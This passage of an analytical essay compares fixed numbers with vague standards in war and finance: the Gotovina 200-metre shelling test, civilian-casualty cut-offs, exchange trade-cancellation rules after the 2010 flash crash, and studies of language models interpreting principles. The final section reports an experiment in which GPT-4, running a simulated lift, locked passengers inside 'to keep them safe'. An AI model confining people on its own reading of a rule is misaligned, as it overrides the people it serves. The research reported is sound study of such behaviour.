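| ICRC: no targeting of people | A target profile for human beings, or proof that the weapon selected people by itself | An enemy who captures one with its software intact |
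| ICRC: no civilians present | Images or witnesses placing civilians in the area, and proof of autonomous operation | Outsiders for the first part, rarely for the second |
| US–Chinese understanding | An agreed text, which does not exist | Nobody |

The critics of vagueness are right about the first and last rows. No ordinary record could prove a breach of either, because the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there was a breach. But the ICRC's clauses show that exact wording is not enough to make a breach provable. From the ground, a drone that has chosen its own target looks the same as one that a pilot is steering by radio, and some weapons can switch between the two modes. The firing ban on the India–China border was easier to police in this respect, because everyone nearby can hear a shot.

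Outsiders could check who made the decision only with records like those the Senate committee wants weapons to keep. A log could show whether a person chose the target and how many seconds she took, but the state that owns the log has a strong incentive to release it only when it clears the state of blame.

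## Numbers put in place of a standard: the 200-metre test and civilian casualty thresholds

A treaty on autonomous weapons would join a body of law that already covers every attack in war, and two of that law's main requirements are standards. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. (Proportionality in self-defence is a different test.)

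Judges and military commanders have tried to make these standards easier to apply by adding a number. A court in The Hague chose a distance of 200 metres almost sixteen years after the shelling it was judging. American commanders set a threshold for expected civilian deaths before strikes took place, and used it to decide who had to approve each strike.

### From lists to judgment, and partly back

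Cohen (2008), in *Rules and Standards in the Application of International Humanitarian Law*, argued that the law of war had moved from rules towards standards, using Kaplow's distinction between the two. Cohen attributed the change to courts, which had begun to examine how armies fight. Some of the older rules were very exact. For example, the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war requires a captor to advance eight Swiss francs a month to a prisoner below the rank of sergeant and 75 to a general.

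Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, found a partial shift from rules to standards in earlier treaty negotiations. In 1956 the Red Cross drafted a rule that an attack on a town must not cause destruction beyond the "immediate surroundings" of its target, and some participants suggested fixing the limit at 300 metres. Additional Protocol I, the treaty that states adopted in 1977, instead prohibits attacks whose expected harm would be "excessive". Draft air-war rules of 1923 had listed lawful targets. Under the 1977 treaty, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time, so a bridge may be a lawful target one week and not the next. Negotiators kept some rules, including a ban on bombarding several clearly separate objectives in a town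 as if they were one.

Townley also thought public scrutiny was pushing the law back towards rules. Human rights groups and UN inquiries now report on attacks within days, but they rarely see the attacker's intelligence or orders. They can see the crater, the type of weapon and the dead, so they prefer tests that depend on those facts. Townley warned that unless governments offered something clearer, the public might judge attacks by their effects alone, or demand bans on weapons that have lawful uses. The 200-metre test is an example of the errors a court can make when it reasons from effects.

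### One shell in twenty

In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Serb-held region of Krajina in Operation Storm. Troops under General Ante Gotovina fired about 1,200 shells and rockets at the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac. Each town contained at least one lawful target. To convict Gotovina over the shelling, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had to decide whether he had ordered his troops to attack those targets or the towns themselves.

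The trial judges accepted that a crew had fired at a target they considered lawful if the round landed within 200 metres of it, and counted rounds that fell further away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. In April 2011 they convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

About one round in twenty failed the 200-metre test. Townley puts the share at 4.5 per cent, and a group of military lawyers who criticised the judgment put it at "just under 5%". A commenter on the Opinio Juris post *Significant Problems with the Gotovina Expert Report (Updated)* (2012) counted 65 rounds out of 1,200, or 5.4 per cent.

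The judges also had other evidence, including Gotovina's order of 2 August to shell the towns and accounts from people who were in Knin. Opinio Juris pointed out that the critics had discussed only Knin. The judges found no military use for a factory and a cold store on the army's list of planned targets at Benkovac, and that finding did not depend on the 200-metre test.

The appeal judgment, ICTY (2012), sets out what three witnesses had told the trial judges about accuracy.

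| Witness | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Konings, a Dutch artillery expert | A 155 mm shell fired from 14.5 km can vary by up to 55 m in range from internal causes, and by 18 to 60 m for each external factor, such as wind |
| Rajčić, the artillery chief in Gotovina's command | A 130 mm gun firing from 26 km has an error of about 70 to 75 m in distance |
| Leslie, chief of staff of the UN force around Knin | A first shot within 400 m of the target is acceptable |

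None of them suggested 200 metres. The trial judges said they lacked the detailed evidence to determine the error precisely, then adopted 200 metres as a reasonable interpretation of what they had heard. Prosecutors later defended it as a generous maximum.

Konings's evidence supports error estimates both above and below 200 metres. He named muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density as external factors. If each of the four shifts the shell by 60 metres in the same direction, the total error is 55 + 4 × 60 = 295 metres. If they are independent, they partly cancel out, and the usual method of combining them gives √(55² + 4 × 60²), or about 132 metres. His evidence was for a gun 14.5 kilometres away, but the guns firing at Knin were 25 to 27 kilometres away, and he said that errors grow with distance.

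### Why the number failed on appeal

All five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges erred in deriving the 200-metre figure, according to the ICTY's courtroom summary. The figure matched no evidence, and the trial judgment did not explain it. The trial judges had rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because he might have ignored factors such as wind, but their own figure did not account for wind either. They had applied one distance to four towns, although the guns were up to eight kilometres further from some towns than from others. For Obrovac, they had made no finding about the guns' location or type. They had also applied the 200 metres to rocket launchers, which are less accurate than guns.

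The judges then split three to two over the remaining evidence. The majority held that without a reliable error range, even the most distant impacts could not prove an unlawful attack, partly because crews might have been firing at army vehicles moving through Knin. In November 2012, the majority acquitted Gotovina.

The split is easier to understand with some arithmetic. A distance cut-off means little unless the court knows how many properly aimed shells would miss by that much. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, s, in each direction. The share of shells landing more than r metres from the point of aim is then

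e^(−r² / 2s²)

If s is 82 metres, 5 per cent of properly aimed shells will land more than 200 metres away, which is about the share the trial judges condemned. But on the same curve, fewer than one shell in 100,000 will land more than 400 metres away. Gotovina's lawyers said that 13 impacts fell beyond 400 metres, and the ICTY noted that the prosecution did not dispute this. Prosecutors said that some shells had landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified target.

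So the share of impacts beyond 200 metres could have an entirely innocent explanation, but the 13 more distant impacts need a different one, such as faulty ammunition, a moving target or an attack on the town. The majority was right that the court could not choose between these explanations with the evidence it had, though the dissenters had reason to think that the distant impacts still had some value as evidence. Accuracy data for the guns used, at the ranges they fired from, would have helped far more than any single cut-off.

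Gotovina could not have known about the 200-metre limit in 1995, so it gave him none of the warning that usually justifies a rule. Yet it was as rigid as a rule. A shell that landed 201 metres from a target counted against him and one that landed 199 metres away did not, whatever the gun or the weather. Chesney and Blank (2012), in *On Determining Whether Artillery Fire Was Directed at Civilians Purposefully*, report that the military lawyers complained the test amounted to strict liability for commanders who attack lawful targets in populated areas.

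Had the test survived, later commanders could have protected themselves from prosecution by listing more targets, which would have done little to make civilians safer. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers 12.6 hectares, so listing 20 well-spaced targets would have excused shells landing anywhere in 2.5 square kilometres of a town.

A distance worked out in advance for each gun and range would avoid many of these faults. The appeal judges did not propose one, and they took no position on how inaccurate a weapon may be before using it in a particular place becomes unlawful. *Hardly the Tadić of Targeting* (Ariav, 2015) describes the trial and appeal judgments in its subtitle as "missed opportunities" to clarify the law.

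An autonomous launcher could make much of this inference unnecessary. If it recorded the point of aim, muzzle velocity and wind for each shot, a court could compare the intended target with the crater. The court would still need the army to hand over the log, and have to decide whether the target was lawful.

### A number that decides who approves a strike

Casualty thresholds use a number for a different purpose. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) describes the five-level procedure American staff use to estimate civilian harm before a planned strike. At the early levels, planners check whether the weapon could damage any nearby civilian buildings, and whether a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of attack would spare them. If civilians would still be at risk, planners estimate how many the strike would kill or injure.

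In simplified form, the estimate multiplies the area affected by the number of people per square metre and the chance that each person is hit. In an invented example, a bomb would affect 2,000 square metres of an apartment block and kill 30 per cent of the people there. At night, with one person for every 50 square metres, planners would expect 12 deaths. By day, with one person for every 200 square metres, they would expect three.

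The "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" is the casualty estimate above which the decision moves to a higher commander. With a cut-off of ten, the local commander could decide on the daytime strike but would have to refer the night-time one.

The best-known casualty threshold comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The New York Times reported in July of that year that air commanders had needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them. Perhaps commanders sent him only strong cases, or the review was a formality. By the 3/N formula, 50 approvals without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6 per cent.

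Commanders in the campaign against Islamic State started with a much lower threshold. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign, later said that the threshold for a low-level enemy commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. In April 2016 USA Today reported that new rules in several areas allowed strikes likely to kill up to ten civilians, depending on the target.

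American doctrine later dropped the cut-off value as a standard term. Orders for an operation can still specify what risk to civilians each commander may accept. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm set no replacement figure and focused on better information, planning and investigation.

Reports about Israel describe much higher thresholds. According to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, an order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier Gaza conflicts, officers had seldom been allowed to risk ten. The Israeli magazine +972 had reported in April 2024 that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. These accounts rely largely on unnamed officers.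 The Israeli military said it assessed the proportionality of each strike individually and followed the law.

### The judgment left on both sides of the line

A cut-off of this kind does not determine which strikes are lawful. Suppose the cut-off is ten civilian deaths. A strike on an empty army lorry that would kill five civilians falls below it, but the harm is probably excessive, and the local commander must refuse the strike. A superior may approve a strike that would kill 40 civilians and stop a chemical attack on a city, because it may well be lawful despite exceeding the cut-off.

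This makes a badly chosen number less dangerous than it was in *Gotovina*. A cut-off that is too low wastes senior officers' time and may let a target escape. If it is too high, junior officers are left with grave decisions, though they still have a duty to refuse excessive attacks. Commanders also know the number beforehand, and an investigator can check it against the casualty estimate and the name of the person who approved the strike. This design fits Schauer's account of rules as a way to allocate power, because the number limits what an officer may decide but does not determine the decision.

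A numerical cut-off could also limit escalation, but it would have to be based on something other than expected casualties. A strike expected to kill one military adviser from a nuclear-armed country might do far more to widen a war than one expected to kill 15 local civilians. Yet a casualty cut-off of ten would let the local commander approve the first strike and require higher approval only for the second.

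### How a referral line becomes a permission

Officers under pressure may start to treat any figure below the cut-off as acceptable. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon in 2003, called 30 the "magic number". The wording of an order can encourage this thinking. Telling an officer that she "may risk up to 20 civilians" sounds like permission, while telling her to refer anything above 20 makes it clearer that she must still judge the strikes below that number herself.

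A limit per strike also doesn't limit the total. Under a cut-off of 20, one hundred strikes a day, each expected to kill 19 civilians, would mean 1,900 expected deaths and no referrals. Planners could also avoid referral by dividing a strike expected to kill 30 people into two expected to kill 15 each. The New York Times reported that an Israeli order of 8 October 2023 did set a daily limit of 500 civilians endangered by strikes, and that the military removed it two days later. Israeli officials described that figure as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, told the newspaper that officers might have read it as a quota to reach.

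The estimate can be wrong, and an officer who wants to avoid a referral has a reason to prefer a low one. Both investigations described Israeli planners estimating the number of people in a building from the fall in the surrounding area's population. If a building normally held 40 people and three-quarters of the neighbourhood had left, this method would put ten people inside, but the building might hold 60 if displaced relatives had moved in. Such a method can keep strikes below a cut-off of 20 without anyone falsifying the estimate.

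Auditors can look for deliberately lowered estimates by counting the strikes at each estimated number of civilian deaths, without investigating every strike. If planners estimate honestly, the count should change fairly smoothly from one estimate to the next. If a campaign with a cut-off of ten records 60 strikes with an estimate of ten and only four with an estimate of 11, somebody has probably adjusted the figures or the plans. Some adjustments are welcome, such as choosing a smaller bomb, so auditors would then have to read the files to see what was changed. Comparing estimates with the number of people actually killed would be a better test, but it requires investigations on the ground that militaries often cannot or do not carry out.

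Artificial intelligence makes these problems harder to limit. Vestner argues that software needs explicit parameters, so using it will gradually turn the vague parts of targeting law into numbers. In his examples, an army might program a system to treat a target as military at 80 per cent certainty, or to skip a precaution with less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing harm. Researchers have already built a model of proportionality that assigns numerical weights and probabilities to civilian harm and military advantage, then compares them. The result depends on the weights, and the law does not specify how many civilian lives destroying a radar is worth.

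A court could at least examine explicit weights, which it cannot do with a commander's unrecorded impression. But the US military's law of war manual says that comparing such different things does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis. Somebody would also have to choose the weights in advance, without knowing what the radar would be protecting when the attack took place.

Software can also produce targets far faster than officers can assess them. +972 reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a suspected militant identified by an AI system called Lavender, although they knew it was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that such systems were only tools for analysts. If the reported error rate is right, about one in ten strikes on people Lavender picked would target the wrong person.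 Those strikes would bring no military advantage, so if the attacker knew of the error, any expected civilian deaths would be excessive. A casualty cut-off would not prevent these strikes, because it limits only the expected number of bystander deaths and does not test whether the target was correctly identified.

An officer whose estimate falls below the cut-off still has to ask whether the harm would be excessive. A program that only checks whether the estimate is below 20 will approve destroying an empty lorry even if the strike is expected to kill 19 people.

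## Discretion replaced by fixed percentages: stock exchanges after the crash of 6 May 2010

American stock exchanges also replaced a judgment with fixed numbers, after a crash in 2010 that lasted about 20 minutes. The case is civilian, but trading programs, like autonomous weapons, can react to one another faster than anyone can intervene. The case is unusually well documented because the exchanges and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published successive versions of the rule and the objections to it.

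The rule on "clearly erroneous" trades lets an exchange cancel a completed trade if its price was so far from the market price that a person or program had probably made a mistake. The difficulty is deciding how large that gap must be.

### A minimum percentage with discretion above it

Before the crash, exchanges compared the price of a suspect trade with a reference price, usually the price of the previous sale. They could cancel the trade only if the difference reached a minimum: 10 per cent for shares priced at $25 or less, 5 per cent for those up to $50 and 3 per cent for those above $50. If an event affected five or more stocks, the minimum was 10 per cent for all of them. But according to SEC (2010), the order that later changed the system, exchanges could also choose a higher threshold. They therefore followed a rule for the minimum and a standard when choosing any threshold above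 it.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes and regained 543 in about a minute and a half, according to SEC chair Mary Schapiro's *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010). Many market makers, firms that quote prices at which they will buy and sell, had withdrawn and left only placeholder bids of a cent a share. Programs with orders to sell at the best available price sold to those bids. The best bid for Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Schapiro thought people would probably have stopped such sales, whereas automated systems "will follow their coded logic regardless of outcome".

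*Testimony of Eric Noll* (Noll, 2010) gives the timeline of Nasdaq, one of the largest exchanges. Nasdaq called the other exchanges at 3:16 pm to discuss which trades to cancel. By about 4:00 they had agreed to review trades made between 2:40 and 3:00. They debated the threshold for longer, and at 6:03 Nasdaq announced that the exchanges would cancel trades more than 60 per cent away from the last price at or before 2:40. Like the 200-metre test in *Gotovina*, this threshold was chosen after the events to which it was applied.

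### Complaints from both sides of the line

The exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the futures regulator (CFTC) and the SEC. More than two-thirds of the securities were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share.

The report's ETF figures show how much depended on the choice of 60 per cent. During the 20 minutes under review, 32,741 ETF trades took place at least 10 per cent below the 2:40 price, the minimum difference for cancellation. Only 11,080 were more than 60 per cent below it, so the other 21,661, about two-thirds, stood. Some of those lower prices may have been genuine, since the whole market fell by about 5 per cent in a few minutes, but that is unlikely to have persuaded a seller who lost half the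 value of a fund.

In *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?*, Smith described frustration among investors whose losses fell short of the threshold and anger among bargain hunters who lost their gains. Neither group could appeal. Nasdaq argued for leaving many bad trades alone because firms have more reason to prevent mistakes if they have to pay for them. That supports a high threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 60 per cent rather than 40.

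Cancelling a trade can also hurt someone who relied on it. A trader might buy 1,000 shares at $15 during the crash and sell them a minute later at $39, for a profit of $24,000. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she has sold 1,000 shares she doesn't own. Buying them back at $41 turns her profit into a loss of $2,000.

A trader who expects this may stop buying when prices fall, which is when the market most needs buyers. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (Misunderstood Finance, 2010) reproduces a passage from the final official report on the crash, which noted that uncertainty about cancellations can affect traders' strategies. The exchanges' discretion could therefore worsen a crash even before they used it.

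### The new percentages

On 10 September 2010, four months after the crash, the SEC approved rules that removed most of the exchanges' freedom to choose a threshold.

| Situation | Trades to cancel | Discretion that remained |
|---|---|---|
| A price move triggers an automatic pause in one stock | 10, 5 or 3 per cent beyond the price that triggered the pause, depending on the share price | Very little |
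| 5 to 19 stocks, no pause | 10 per cent or more from the reference price | A different reference price in exceptional conditions |
| 20 or more stocks, no pause | 30 per cent or more from the reference price | The reference price and the period under review |
| Fewer than 5 stocks, no pause | At least 10, 5 or 3 per cent from the reference price, depending on the share price | Whether to cancel, given news, faults and other factors |

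From June 2010, exchanges also began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved 10 per cent within the previous five. Some trades could still go through before every market had paused, so the rule in the first row was needed to deal with them.

Two firms that commented on the proposals pointed out that fixing the percentage achieves less if the exchanges can still choose the price from which to measure it. BATS, another exchange, replied that the last sale is sometimes a poor reference, and that choosing the percentage had caused the delay on 6 May. Another firm preferred a "principles-based approach" to numerical thresholds, especially for rarely traded shares and after important news. It wanted to keep a standard because a price that looks absurd may be a correct response to a recent event.

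Basing the threshold on the number of stocks affected also created an opportunity for manipulation. The exchanges would cancel a purchase made at 15 per cent below the reference price if an event affected 19 stocks, but would let it stand if the event affected 20. A trader who had bought cheaply in 19 stocks could therefore gain by causing one bad trade in a twentieth. The SEC answered that it would pursue manipulation and review the thresholds during a trial period. Sunstein's objection that people exploit exact rules applies here, although a market regulator can punish people who do this, while a navy usually can't.

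### Preventing the trade

Cancelling trades afterwards was still a poor remedy, and on 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a system to prevent trades that would need cancelling. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes this "limit up-limit down" system, introduced in 2013. Software calculates a band around a share's average price over the past five minutes and rejects trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

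The table follows a share that was trading at $20 before a sudden fall, during which somebody sold it for $15. The bands are 10 per cent, as in one exchange's examples.

| Rule | Sales the exchange cancels or prevents | The sale at $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crash, many stocks affected | Could cancel at $18 or less, but might choose a lower price | Nobody can tell in advance |
| Decision of 6 May 2010 | Cancels at $8 or less | Stands |
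| September 2010, after a pause triggered at $18 | Cancels at $16.20 or less | Cancelled |
| September 2010, no pause, 5 to 19 stocks | Cancels at $18 or less | Cancelled |
| September 2010, no pause, 20 or more stocks | Cancels at $14 or less | Stands |
| Price bands of $18 to $22 | Prevents any sale below $18 | Cannot happen |

The bands limit how fast a price can move, but not how far. If the share trades just above $18 for five minutes, the band shifts to roughly $16.20 to $19.80, and the price can fall again. This suits a market because a company may really have lost half its value. A limit on escalation built the same way would stop a sudden jump from warning shots to missiles but might allow the same change in small steps.

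For nine years, exchanges could cancel trades that the price bands had allowed. A share with a reference price of $50 could have a band of $45 to $55, but the cancellation rule covered trades at least 5 per cent away from the reference price. Software would allow a sale at $46, and an exchange could later cancel it. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee recommended that trades inside the bands should stand.

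The exchanges adopted that principle in October 2022 and made permanent a set of rules that had been on trial for 12 years. Kaplow's point that rules take more work to write than standards seems, if anything, understated here. The 2022 text still appears to be the basis of the rules in 2026. Under the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Nasdaq BX, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), exchanges can still review trades outside normal hours, trades in securities without bands, and trades that a technical fault let through. They can also review a trade inside the bands if the reference price was wrong.

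One of the notice's examples shows why that last exception is needed. A large buy order pushes a $20 share to $22 and triggers a pause, during which the buyer cancels the order. When trading resumes, the only remaining quotes are an offer to buy at $10 and an offer to sell at $90. The software takes the midpoint, $50, and sets bands of $45 to $55. These bands follow the rule but block every sensible price. An exchange officer may then exercise judgment under a standard, deciding that $50 "clearly deviated from the theoretical value of the security" and measuring from $22 instead.

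The percentages can also miss a mistake that everyone shares. In 2010, certain shares in the bank U.S. Bancorp traded for days at about a tenth of their real value after investors misunderstood an exchange offer. A test based on the last sale could not catch this, because each wrong price was close to the one before. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had to file an emergency rule to cancel the trades. SEC (2014) approved a general provision for such cases, requiring an officer to cancel the trades regardless of the percentages.

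### August 2015 and March 2020

American shares fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015 because of fears about China's economy. The bands caused 1,278 trading pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. A BATS executive put the figure at 1,529 in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016), which also reports that about 83 per cent of the pauses were in ETFs.

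Two safeguards had interfered with each other. The NYSE's own protections against a sell-off kept nearly half the shares that the ETFs held from trading at the opening. With so many underlying prices missing, ETF prices fell rapidly and hit their price bands. Each safeguard had a reasonable purpose, but testing them separately would probably not have revealed the problem.

Five years after the percentages were published, traders were also still unsure how the exchanges would apply the cancellation rule in a market-wide event, according to Reggie Browne, who ran ETF trading at the broker Cantor Fitzgerald. He said later clarifications let him trade in the "stormiest of markets" without fearing that exchanges would undo his trades.

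The exchanges then adjusted how the bands worked. They found that most pauses occurred in securities that had not traded in the opening auction. For these securities, the software had used the midpoint of the opening quotes as the reference price. SEC staff recorded that this midpoint was often badly skewed and that the exchanges changed the method on 18 July 2016. In 2019 the exchanges removed the double-width bands that had applied at the opening and, for many shares, at the close.

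There were only 68 pauses on 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, and BATS cited this as a sign of improvement. The new method for reference prices cannot explain the difference, because it took effect more than three weeks later. The clarified cancellation rules may have helped, or the opening may have been more orderly.

A separate rule halts the whole market when an index falls by a fixed percentage. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell as much as 9.16 per cent, just short of the 10 per cent at which a market-wide halt could begin. Regulators later switched the test to the S&P 500, a broader index, and lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent. The S&P 500 had been down about 8.5 per cent at its low in the 2010 crash, so the new threshold would have triggered a halt. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the rule halted trading for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18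 March. The halts took effect across the exchanges without a debate about whether conditions were bad enough, but they did not always stop the fall. On 16 March the S&P 500 still closed about 12 per cent down.

### What exchanges have that opposing forces lack

The exchanges could change their rules together because, unlike rival navies, they all answered to one authority, the SEC. Schapiro met their leaders four days after the crash, and the exchanges filed coordinated proposals the following month. Even in finance, the SEC's authority was incomplete, because a separate regulator oversaw the futures market, where prices had fallen first.

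Investigators also had records that no military inquiry into a clash between rivals could expect. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that they collected the best quotes on each exchange for more than 7,800 securities, for every millisecond of the day. However, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-774*, the head of the brokerage industry's own regulator complained that orders moved among some 50 trading platforms without a consolidated audit trail. Investigators could still demand the missing data, whereas rival navies would keep separate logs on separate clocks.

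Software can calculate a 10 per cent change in a share's price because everyone measures the price in dollars. Provocation has no agreed unit, and the 500-metre rule showed that distance is only a partial measure of it.

The largest difference is that an exchange can cancel a trade, though doing so sometimes leaves a trader with an unexpected loss. A military cannot undo a missile strike on an aircraft, so it has much less use for the cancellation rule than for the bands and pauses, which act beforehand.

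The effect of a pause can depend on whether everyone stops. During the crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software halted trading in an important S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. The contract traded only on that exchange's system, so nobody could carry on elsewhere. The NYSE, by contrast, slowed trading in individual shares while other exchanges kept going. It did not have to cancel any trades, although most of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade there anyway. Critics said that its pauses had sent orders to other markets and made prices there fall further. Similarly, if a drone boat pauses and its opponent does not, the boat's operators have time to think, but the opponent has time to fire.

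## Standards applied by language models: what the experiments show

Provocation, unlike a fall in a share price, has no agreed unit, so a navy that wants software to "avoid provocative manoeuvres" has to give it that instruction in words. Today, the software that interprets the instruction would almost certainly be a large language model, which is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and then trained further to follow instructions. Most of the evidence on how these models apply vague standards comes from law, where researchers have compared them with lay people, examiners and judges.

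### How a learned judge reaches a verdict

The judge receives the text of the standard, a description of the case and an instruction about the form of the answer. For the drone boat, the description might give positions, speeds, recent incidents and the manoeuvre that the navigation software proposes. The model turns the text into numbers, passes them through layers of fixed parameters and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until there is a verdict, usually with a few sentences explaining it. Another program then stops the boat or lets it proceed.

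A language model interprets "provocative" using what it learned in training, without having to look up a definition. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happens in constitutional AI, a training method from the developer Anthropic. People write a list of principles. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle, and those choices are used to train the final model. The final model thus learns the first model's reading of a vague phrase long before a navy adds its own standard.

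He and colleagues give an example of how an unstated interpretation of a rule can affect a model's actions. They put GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in charge of an imaginary lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. After one passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked for the lobby, and the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out under the same wording of the law, on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

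Models' answers also depend on how a question is worded. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) rephrased questions about the meaning of legal terms while keeping their content as constant as possible, and the models' answers changed. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-5, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, gave fairly consistent answers to reworded questions but still matched human answers poorly. Newer models may therefore become more consistent without matching human answers any better.

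A model can answer the same question differently after its supplier updates it. The update alters the model's parameters, which may change how it applies the term "provocative".

Verdicts also vary by chance, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. Suppose the model returns "provocative" nine times out of ten for a borderline manoeuvre, and the boat queries the model again every second while it waits. The chance of at least one "harmless" within ten seconds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. To prevent this, a navy would have to switch off the random choice or make the first verdict final.

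### Five readers of the same principle

To measure how much interpretations differ, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its model Claude as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five models then judged whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two of those principles, including one that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of the conversations.

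Requiring all five models to agree is a demanding test. If each model independently departed from the common reading in only 13 per cent of cases, the panel would still split about half the time. The results for the two worst principles imply a departure rate of around 32 per cent, which is hard to attribute to the strictness of the test. All five were fairly small models that anyone can download, and larger ones might agree more. But two came from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family, so the panel was less varied than five unrelated models would have been.

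Telling the models how to interpret the principles generally reduced disagreement. To test this, He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions based on methods that lawyers use, including a narrow reading that sticks to the text and a broad one that follows the purpose. They tried the instructions on the five principles that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Giving no instruction produced the highest or nearly the highest disagreement on every principle. Without instructions, the models usually read principles broadly, but most of them read a few narrowly, such as the one against offending non-western cultural traditions.

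This affects one of the drone boat's unclear cases, pointing a fire-control radar at a warship from three kilometres away. A narrow reading of "avoid provocative manoeuvres" permits this because aiming a radar is not a manoeuvre, while a broad reading prohibits it. If a navy does not specify which reading applies, it leaves that decision to whoever trained the model.

Rewriting the principle worked better still. For this test, He and colleagues had a single model read each principle in all 12 ways and scored the disagreement from 0, when every reading led to the same verdict, to 1, when the verdicts split evenly. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413, about the same as if one of the 12 readings had differed from the rest in every conversation. After a second model reworded it as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", it scored 0.033, equivalent to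 one reading differing in about 8 per cent of conversations. Only one model did the judging, so the result does not show that different models would agree on the new text.

The rewording could also change what a principle required. One principle originally required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the revised version required it not to "promote or condone" torture. A response that doesn't mention torture satisfies the revised version but arguably not the original. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions found no substantial change of meaning, but this revision replaced a duty to act with a ban, which is easier to apply. He and colleagues warn that consistency does not guarantee the result the drafter intended. An editor could make a model's verdicts on the drone boat more consistent by replacing "provocative manoeuvres" with "pointing weapons or fire-control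 radars at foreign ships", but the limit would then be close to a rule and would miss other provocative manoeuvres.

### When a model turns a standard into a number

Ordinary people apply the legal standard of reasonableness, for instance on juries, so their answers are a natural comparison for those of language models. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models 25 questions, such as how many weeks late a building project may reasonably run and how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. About half of the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. Each model answered each question 20 times and was told to give only a number, without reasoning.

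Patel and colleagues concluded that the models broadly tracked human judgment. None of their three statistical tests found a difference between models and people on the delayed building project or on how many inappropriate comments a co-worker may make before somebody should report them. On 20 of the 25 questions, though, the spread of answers differed significantly, and the models' answers usually clustered more tightly. Almost all the models said a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat. Most models set the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park at $50, whereas the typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median. Patel and colleagues described the models as treating a standard as a rule.

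The models also leaned towards the government.

| Question | Middle human answer | Middle model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |

Patel and colleagues wrote that the models were not wildly far from people on any question, but this is hard to reconcile with the last row. American law gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice, so the models may have been recalling statutes rather than judging reasonableness on those questions. Their answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates. A navy would have more reason to worry about differences between nationalities, which the survey did not compare.

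Examiners and judges also disagree with one another more than models do. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. They all agreed where the marking regulations specified how to treat an answer, but where the regulations did not, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the reading most examiners chose. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases and found that the models' sentences varied much less than the judges'.

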